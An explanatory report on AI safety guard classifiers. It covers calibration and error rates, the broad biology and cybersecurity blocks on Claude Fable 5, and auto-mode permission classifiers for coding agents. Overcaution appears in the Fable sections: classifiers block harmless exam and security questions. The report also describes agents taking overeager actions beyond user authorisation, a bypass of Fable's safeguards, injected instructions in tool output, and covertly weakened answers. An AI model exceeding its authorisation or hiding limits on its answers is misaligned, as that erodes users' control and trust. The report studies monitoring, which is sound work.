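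The rule fails if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a guard assigns a 0.02 probability of harm to a certain kind of message, but one in five of these messages is harmful. With a threshold of 0.05, the guard permits them all. If a false block counts as a loss of 1 and a permitted harmful message as a loss of 19, the average loss per message is 0.2 × 19 = 3.8. Blocking them all would reduce it to 0.8.

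### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how far a guard's probabilities are off is the expected calibration error. It uses the guard's confidence, which is the probability of the label it chose. The calculation sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct:

calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|.

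Suppose a guard gives 60 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95, of which 48 are correct, and 40 verdicts with a confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and 0 in the second. The first bin holds 60% of the verdicts, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

A guard can have a low calibration error without being useful. If half the test messages are harmful, a guard that outputs 0.5 for every message has a calibration error of zero. Averaging the error over all messages can also hide large errors on one kind of message. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as guards. Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of only 0.03 on harmful messages but 0.73 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged most of the harmless ones.

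All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a common remedy, divides the score difference by a constant fitted on labelled examples. Hu found that the best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Dividing doesn't change which label is more likely, so the models' verdicts stayed the same at a threshold of 0.5, but they can change at other thresholds. For example, a score difference of −9 gives a probability of harm of about 0.0001, but after division by 9 the probability is 0.27. With a threshold of 0.05, the guard would then block a message that it permitted before the correction.

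Calibration error is computed only from the messages in a test set, so a low error doesn't show that a guard model is well calibrated on other kinds of messages. If the test set contains no questions about copyright, the guard could assign any probabilities to such questions without changing the measured error.

Calibration varies widely between test sets. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured it for 13 guards on seven public sets. Llama Guard 3 had a calibration error of 0.02 on one set and 0.27 on another, and the largest Qwen3Guard model ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. An operator who checked either guard only on its best set would trust its probabilities far too much on its worst.

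### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common kind of neural network becomes more confident as inputs get less familiar. A ReLU network consists of simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input.

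The proof follows a straight line outward from the origin. Let *x* be the direction and *α* the distance travelled, so that the input is *αx*. Because there are only finitely many regions with flat boundaries, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the difference between the scores of two classes is

*α* × (slope difference in direction *x*) + constant.

If the slope difference is not zero, the gap between the scores grows without limit with distance, and the confidence tends to 1. With a slope difference of 0.5 and a constant of 0, the confidence is 0.88 at a distance of 4, 0.993 at 10 and 0.99995 at 20. The slope difference is zero in only a negligible share of directions, unless two classes have exactly the same slopes throughout a region. Hein and colleagues consider that hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

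A confident block at speed 14 is correct if danger keeps rising with speed, but the network would be just as confident if the trend reversed beyond the training data. Temperature scaling does not solve this, since dividing the scores by 9 only means that confidence reaches the same level nine times as far out.

Hein and colleagues also studied networks with a different bias, which score inputs by their similarity to the training examples. This similarity fades with distance, so far from the data these networks give every class about the same probability, much as a Gaussian process returns to its prior. Hein and colleagues also proposed training ReLU image classifiers to be unsure about noise images, which made them less confident on unrelated photographs too.

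The theorem shows that a classifier can be almost certain about inputs for which it has no evidence. It does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range. It also does not cover typical guard models, because their inputs are sequences of words from a fixed vocabulary and they contain components that are not piecewise linear. Only tests can show whether a guard's confidence drops on unfamiliar messages.

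This matters for operators who send doubtful messages to human reviewers, because a new kind of message that a guard misclassifies with high confidence never reaches a reviewer. In Hu's tests, handing over the half of the messages on which the guard was least confident cut the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4% for one model, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for another.

### Error rates and rare harm

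Hu also compared four guard models with the six general-purpose models on six public collections. Each collection contributed about 200 messages, about half of them harmful.

| Model | False-block rate | False-permit rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
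| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

All four guards blocked fewer harmless messages than the general-purpose models did on average, but two of them missed far more harmful ones. ShieldGemma, whose written policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the harmful messages in a collection with 14 types. It evidently tends to permit messages its policy doesn't cover. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because the training data of each overlap with one of the six collections. The general-purpose models were mostly small and dated from 2025 or earlier. A newer small model, GPT-5.4 mini, flagged 9.7% of harmless messages and missed 19.4% of harmful ones on a slightly larger set of collections.

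In most deployments, far fewer than half of the messages are harmful. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts, 100 (1%) of them harmful. At the rates in the table, Llama Guard 3 would block about 65 of the harmful prompts (65.5%) and about 475 of the 9,900 harmless ones (4.8%), so 12% of its blocks would be correct.

| Guard | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmful prompts permitted | Harmless prompts blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
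|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65 | 35 | 475 | 12% |
| WildGuard 7B | 89 | 11 | 1,297 | 6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50 | 50 | 376 | 12% |

At the same error rates, 93% of Llama Guard 3's blocks would be correct on a test set where half the messages are harmful. If only 1% of messages were harmful, its false-block rate would have to fall from 4.8% to about 0.7% for half of its blocks to be correct.

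Which guard is better depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common harmful prompts are. WildGuard lets through 24 fewer harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3 but blocks 822 more harmless ones. It is the better choice only if letting through a harmful prompt is more than about 35 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If 10% of prompts were harmful, that threshold would fall to just over 3 times.

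A change in the share of harmful messages also throws off the probabilities themselves. Elkan proves how to correct them, provided that the harmful messages are still of the same kinds as before and so are the harmless ones. The correction is easiest to write with odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*):

new odds = old odds × (new odds of harm overall) / (old odds of harm overall).

Suppose a guard is well calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, and it gives a message a 0.9 probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. Where only 1% of messages are harmful, those odds must be multiplied by 1/99, which gives 9/99, or a probability of about 0.083. A message would need a score of 0.99 to be as likely harmful as harmless. This correction requires only the new share of harmful messages, but no such formula exists for new kinds of message.

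### Asking which label explains the text

Most guards learn to predict a single word, the label. They can learn to rely on any feature that separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones, even if it has little to do with harm. Lek and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by pairing each of 250 safe responses with a harmless prompt and then with a harmful one, and asking each guard to judge only the response. When the prompt was harmful, the share of responses labelled unsafe was 42 percentage points higher for Qwen3Guard and 31 points higher for WildGuard.

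Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, works the other way round and compares how well each label explains the text. It uses a language model that can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, and judges a message as follows:

1. Place the label "unsafe" next to the message, hide about 15% of the message's words at random, and compute how probable the model finds the hidden words.
2. Do the same with the label "safe".
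3. Repeat with three random selections of words for each label and average the results.

The score is

log(probability of the text given "unsafe") − log(probability of the text given "safe"),

and the guard blocks the message if the score is positive. If harmful and harmless messages are equally common, the probability of harm is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). In the test with matched responses, the harmful prompt raised LLaDA-Guard's share of unsafe verdicts by only 6 points. ShieldGemma's share did not rise at all, because it uses separate instructions for judging responses, so this shortcut has a simpler remedy too.

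The table compares calibration errors and log loss, averaged over the seven test sets. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the guard gave the correct label, and it penalises confident errors heavily. A wrong verdict has a log loss of 0.92 at 60% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

| Guard | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.47 |
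| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.118 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.48 |

LLaDA-Guard had the best average on both measures, though Granite Guardian, a conventional guard from IBM, came close on log loss. Lek and colleagues also found that LLaDA-Guard gave few wrong verdicts with a confidence above 90%, while Qwen3Guard gave substantially more. But on two of the seven sets, LLaDA-Guard's calibration error was 0.15 or more, about twice that of Llama Guard 3.

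It is less certain that the new scoring method caused the improvement. When Lek and colleagues had the same model predict the label directly, it classified messages less accurately on all five sets they compared. But they had trained the model to reconstruct text under each label, so the comparison does not show how accurate it would be if trained to predict labels.

A guard that compares how well two labels explain a text can still give unfamiliar text an extreme score. Suppose a single number describes each message, and harmless messages follow a bell curve around 0 and harmful ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The score of a message at *x* is then 2*x* − 2. At *x* = 10 the score is 18, so the guard rates the message as almost certainly harmful, although either curve would almost never produce it. The score depends only on how much more probable the text is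 under one label than the other, even if it is very improbable under both. The guard could also check for text that is improbable under both labels, but that would be a density test like the one that rated house numbers as more normal than the training images.

### Topics missing from the training data

The most direct test of a guard on unfamiliar messages is to remove a topic from its training data. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, did this with LEG, a guard about a hundredth the size of Llama Guard 3. They picked four topics of harm at random, removed every training example about them, and compared the result with a guard trained on everything. The table gives F1 scores, calculated as twice the number of correct blocks, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all false blocks and false permits.

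| Topic | F1, topic in the training data | F1, topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

The guard still performed well on three of the four removed topics. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that it learned general signs of harm instead of memorising the vocabulary of each topic. But some of the removed topics closely resembled topics in the remaining data. For instance, another topic about harmful misinformation stayed in, so the guard had already seen material similar to disinformation. Copyright, the exception, probably had no similar topic in the data. A request for the text of a novel looks much like an ordinary request about books, and it is a violation only because of who owns the text.

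The drop for copyright is larger than it looks from the F1 scores. The data set assigns topics only to harmful prompts, so the test for each topic presumably contained no harmless ones. In that case, an F1 score of 62.2% means the guard caught about 45% of the copyright violations, compared with 77% when it had trained on the topic.

Scores also drop when the test messages come from another source. The largest version of LEG scored 87.7% on new messages from the collection it had trained on, but 61.7% on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Part of this gap may arise because each collection has its own policy on what counts as harmful.

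*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on messages that break rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 70% of the violations in cybersecurity, 49% in finance, 19% in education and 7.5% in code generation. Many of these rules, such as those against biased code, are probably outside the policy the guard learned. An operator who relies on the guard in these fields is still exposed to the violations it misses. In the social media tests, on average, 70% of a guard's blocks were correct, but it caught only 48% of the violations. Kang and colleagues describe this tendency towards false permits as a general bias of guard models.

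They also conclude that larger guards are not always better, partly because the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 (0.485) than the 8B version (0.423). This is weak evidence because the 1B model scored close to 0.5 in every field, which is about what a coin flip would score, since half the messages were harmful.

Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones (Young, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*). The 91.0% figure may be inflated because some of the public prompts could have been in the model's training data.

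### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Guards also block some unfamiliar but harmless messages, especially those that share words with harmful ones. For example, "kill" is common in violent requests, so a guard that has learned to react to the word may block "How to kill a mosquito". Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to each guard 10% at a time. In many guards, the estimated probability of harm jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as an alarming phrase appeared, even if the rest of the prompt made it harmless.

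They also tested the guards on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. The table lists the false-block rates beside average F1 scores on six collections with both harmful and harmless messages.

| Guard | False-block rate on PHTest | Average F1 on mixed collections |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.8% | 75.8% |
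| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 12.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 23.0% | 84.8% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7% | 82.3% |

The guards with the fewest false blocks on PHTest did worse on the mixed collections. ShieldGemma 27B blocked almost none of the harmless prompts, but its F1 score suggests that it rarely blocked anything. LLaDA-Guard matched the best F1 score with about half as many false blocks as WildGuard, which supports the idea that it relies less on single words.

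Another collection, NotInject, contains harmless prompts with one, two or three words that are typical of attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Granite Guardian wrongly blocked 1.8% of the prompts with one such word, 5.3% of those with two and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rates were 0%, 0.9% and 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma blocked none of the prompts. Each group had only 113 prompts, so Qwen3Guard's 3.5% means four blocked prompts.

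A guard model's training data can matter more than its design. Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG on three different collections and tested it on XSTest, which contains harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. The largest version wrongly blocked 22.0% of the harmless prompts after training on one collection, 11.2% after another and 1.6% after the third. A smaller version's rate ranged from 5.6% to 40.0%. The experiment does not show which property of the data caused the difference.

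Some false blocks on such a test come from the answer format rather than the words in the prompt. Hu had general-purpose models answer (A) to flag a message and (B) to leave it alone. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless XSTest prompts, but only 33% when Hu swapped the two letters. Much of its apparent sensitivity to alarming words was therefore a bias toward answering (A).

Training on harmless prompts with alarming words can remove most of these false blocks, at least for the kind of prompt in the training data. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, studied Chinese legal questions, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a given article of law. The guard wrongly blocked 85 of 238 harmless questions (35.7%) before training on such material, and one afterwards.

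The same training lowered the guard's accuracy on a broader safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%. When Chen mixed general safety examples into the training, accuracy on that test rose to between 64.1% and 65.1%, and the guard still blocked at most one of the harmless legal questions.

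## The biology and cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. The classifiers that block these questions work much like the guard models above. Anthropic has since narrowed the block, and its announcements describe how a developer can move a monitor's boundary after releasing it to the public.

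### The launch and the safety margin

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was no longer certain this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. They beat specialised protein models without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

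Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate such work from harmless biology, so it blocked most requests about biology and chemistry. It uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are probably benign but that the classifier blocks anyway. A request therefore has to look very clearly safe to pass. This works like a low threshold on the probability of harm, which makes sense if allowing a harmful request is far worse than blocking a harmless one.

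The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A jailbreak that gets just past the boundary reaches requests in the margin, which are unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

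### Under 5% of sessions

According to the launch announcement, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and Fortune (2026) reported the same figure. It counts sessions rather than harmless requests and includes justified blocks, so a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US was wrong to call it a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. Secondary reports have also mentioned 0.05% of queries, a figure that does not appear in the launch announcement. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported a figure of about 0.03% of traffic, which concerns a separate restriction on AI development work.

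The share of requests blocked could be much lower than the share of sessions interrupted. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being blocked, interruptions in 5% of sessions would correspond to blocks on about 0.26% of requests. But people who ask about biology could be interrupted far more often than the average user. If 3% of all sessions concerned biology and the classifier interrupted every one of them, the overall share of sessions interrupted could still be under 5%.

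### Why a fallback costs less than a refusal

In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model normally answers blocked requests. Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8. If a classifier wrongly blocks a student's question about natural selection, the student probably still gets an equally useful answer, so the mistake does little harm. Someone who wants help with a dangerous virus gets only what the weaker model can provide.

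Making false blocks less harmful also justifies a wider safety margin. In the earlier example, a false permit was 19 times as bad as a false block, which put the threshold at 5%. If the weaker model's answer preserves 80% of the value, a false block is only one-fifth as bad as before, and the threshold drops to 0.2/19.2, or about 1%. This calculation ignores any harm the weaker model does when it answers a dangerous request.

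A fallback helps less when the request is part of a long task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores for the next version of the model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with Opus 4.8 taking over the cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards blocked. Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. Apart from chance variation, the stricter safeguards lowered the score by about 5 percentage points.

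Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, blocked requests get no answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. An agent can therefore be blocked because of a web page its user never saw.

Users also need to know that a fallback has happened. Anthropic at first enforced its restriction on AI development work by weakening Fable 5's answers without telling users. Goldman reported that it made these interventions visible after researchers objected. A hidden false block does more harm than a visible one because the user may rely on the weakened answer instead of looking for a better one.

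### Complaints and a test with exam questions

Users began complaining almost immediately. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) described users whose harmless questions the model refused. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a security research team at IBM, as saying that the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. The practitioner in SecurityBrief US found that terms central to routine defensive work often triggered the fallback. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

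These reports show that false blocks happened but not how often, because people rarely post about requests that went through. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small outside test that used 120 harmless questions from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Subject | Questions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 15 |
| Virology | 15 | 11 |
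| College chemistry | 15 | 9 |
| College medicine | 15 | 8 |
| Computer security | 15 | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 45 | 0 |

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. According to the write-up, the classifier reacts more strongly to introductory biology than to virology. The evidence for this is weak, because the test had only 15 questions per subject. Four questions from the two subjects were permitted, all of them about virology, and this would happen about one time in 20 if the classifier treated the subjects alike. The test is better evidence of how broad the block was, which Anthropic intended. Because the test included no harmful requests, it cannot show what the breadth achieved.

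The zero for computer security doesn't contradict the security researchers, because the exam questions tested knowledge of the subject, while the researchers were asking the model to do security work.

### The cybersecurity classifier after a reported bypass

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It believed the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and exposed no capability unique to Fable 5.

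Anthropic nevertheless trained a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The training plausibly caused this, because the bypass had, by Anthropic's account, produced only routine defensive work, and a classifier that learns to block it is likely to block similar work by ordinary programmers. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier will handle a new one.

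In a later post, Anthropic listed the four categories that its cybersecurity classifier learns to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
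| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, education | Allow, though the margin causes some false blocks |

Some of these distinctions depend on facts that are not in the request. A penetration test, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses, is legitimate if the system's owner has authorised it. Whether a vulnerability search counts as low-risk depends on what other models can do. A classifier that reads only the conversation lacks these facts, like the robot monitor that receives the speed but not the state of the floor.

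Anthropic later changed the rules as well as the classifier. Users may ask Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that, partly for this reason, users of the coding tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The announcement also describes the change as a 60% reduction in false positives. But some of the interventions that disappeared were correct under the old rules, so the reduction does not measure how much better the classifier became at applying a fixed set of rules.

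### How Anthropic moved the biology boundary

The biology update came on August 7. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the process:

1. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback.
2. It produced new training data based on these rules.
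3. It retrained the classifier on the new data.
4. It checked that the classifier still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research while permitting more harmless ones.

Retraining the classifier on new labels can change the scores it gives, whereas raising the old classifier's threshold permits every request that scores below the new threshold, whether it is about a blood test or a virus. For example, a question about what a high liver test result means is labeled "block" under a rule that blocks nearly all biology, but "allow" under the new rules. After retraining, similar questions should score lower, while requests about engineering a virus can keep their high scores.

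The rules influence the classifier through the training examples, so its verdict on a new kind of request still depends on which examples it treats as similar. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help people interpret lab results but sends toxicology requests to a weaker model. A patient's question about a hospital toxicology screen resembles both kinds of request. Unless the training data contain such questions, the classifier's inductive bias determines which resemblance has more influence on the verdict.

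In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks across the company's products by about 85%. The drop was largest for everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, now to Claude Opus 5.

### What the 85% does not establish

Anthropic's announcements of the launch, the August update and Fable 5.1 give no false-permit rate for the biology classifier. The August post says only that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. Without rates from before and after the change, readers cannot tell whether the classifier became more accurate or merely more permissive.

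Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and the new one blocks only 150 of those 1,000. Fallbacks drop by 85% whether the 150 include all 20 harmful requests or only 10. In the second case, the new classifier misses half the harmful requests that the old one caught.

Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. Its August post applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second description, the figure doesn't cover harmful requests. Neither post gives the share of harmless biology questions that the classifier still blocks. Anthropic's help page says biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it gives no numbers.

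Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

### Whether the broad block was justified

Anthropic justifies its broad classifier by the size of the possible harm. Its assessments found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic also argues that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and that the two can be hard to tell apart even without a disguise. Developing a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it built a better classifier.

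The argument implies that blocking the whole subject has another advantage, which is that an attacker gains nothing by making a dangerous request look like homework if even high-school biology is blocked. Once the classifier permits educational and medical questions, such disguises may work again, so it matters more that the classifier can recognise them.

Critics mainly object that the safeguards reacted to a request's subject instead of its danger. Security researchers lost help with defensive work meant to prevent the attacks that worry Anthropic. The write-up of the exam test argues that false-block rates of 53% to 100% in biology, chemistry and medicine made Fable 5 largely unusable for tutoring and coursework in those fields. It also warns that one blocked request can halt a larger task shared among several agents. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations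 could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

The block on elementary biology is the hardest part to defend as a lasting policy. Anthropic did not defend it as one, and narrowed it after about two months. The block is easier to justify as a temporary measure, since most users lost little and many of the others got a usable answer from the weaker fallback model. But that model helps professional biologists much less, because they need capabilities it lacks. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that dual-use work remained barred after the update.

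### Verified access for life scientists

A better classifier cannot fully solve the problem for professional biologists. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker send the same request, the classifier must treat them alike unless it also receives information about who is asking. Verified access supplies that information by checking users before they get a model with more permissive safeguards.

Anthropic announced plans for such a programme at the June launch. By the release of Fable 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. Participants could use Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for professional research, while its other safeguards stayed in place. At the time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

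The programme had expanded by November 9, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations in biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a parallel Cyber Verification Program for security teams. Verification bases part of the decision on the applicant instead of the request, so a false permit can now also result from approving the wrong organisation or from misuse of an approved account. Scientists without verified access still face the broad block. Anthropic's help page, which covers all versions up to Fable 5.2, advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

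## Automatic permission checks in coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Whether a command is acceptable often depends on what the user asked for. Deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) is routine if the user wanted it gone, but a serious mistake if it holds a colleague's unfinished work. A permission checker is a safety monitor that allows or blocks each command according to whether the user authorised it. Like the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, it reads a conversation that may lack the facts it needs.

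Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, a second language model, called the classifier, makes these decisions instead of the user.

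### What the classifier checks and what it reads

Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent may read and search files freely, because doing so cannot change anything. It may also run commands the user has allowed in advance, although auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any command. Edits to files in the project folder also skip the classifier, because people can review them through version control. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists some exceptions, including the agent's own settings files. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

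The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has submitted. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot mislead the classifier. It also removes the results of earlier commands, since a file or web page may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic left explanations and results in, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, which went beyond what the user wanted. A version that read only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had clearly requested.

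Removing the results can leave the classifier without information it needs. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job, and the agent looks up the job's number. The classifier receives the number in the cancel command but not the list it came from, so it cannot distinguish a number the agent found from one the agent made up.

### Unauthorised until the user says otherwise

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, a list of exceptions and a default rule. Under the default, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the command, because the job may belong to someone else. By contrast, the shield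 of Waga and colleagues counted untried actions as safe by default.

Anthropic later added a rule that applies the same default to missing information. Some delete commands specify their target with a variable whose value appears only in earlier command output. The classifier cannot determine what such a command would delete, so it blocks the command.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes it would otherwise permit. The classifier rereads the conversation at every check to find these limits, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

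The default is an instruction to a language model, which has to determine each time whether the user's words cover the action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

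### Two stages with different biases

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it processes the same text again in the second stage and generates reasoning before its answer. It blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
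| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The benign actions came from 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic employees. At these rates, the first stage flags about 850 of every 10,000 benign actions, and the second stage then permits about 810 of those. The second stage also permits about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage flagged. It can change a block to a permit but not the reverse, so adding it cannot lower the false-permit rate.

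If one in 1,000 checked actions were overeager, the first stage alone would catch about ten more overeager actions per 100,000 checked actions than the full pipeline, but it would also produce about 8,100 more false blocks.

The 17% miss rate comes from 52 overeager actions, about nine of which were missed. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

### What a false block costs

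When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a denial and looks for a safer way to continue. Anthropic says a false block therefore leads to a single retry, and that the agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Without this arrangement, even a low false-block rate would be disruptive. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a rule that ended the session at the first block would stop 55% of sessions with 200 harmless actions. With the first stage alone, the agent would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average.

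OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles blocks in a similar way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of all denials. In the paper's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed a review and the checker denied seven. Codex continued by a safer route after four of these and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

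Retrying after a denial is easy only if there is another acceptable way to do the task. If the user needs exactly the blocked action, the agent cannot finish without help. Claude Code also now gives the agent less information for a retry, since most denials contain only a fixed message instead of an explanation.

### A comparison with 1,053 human reviewers

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

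Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which determines the rest of the table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier permitted | 6 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

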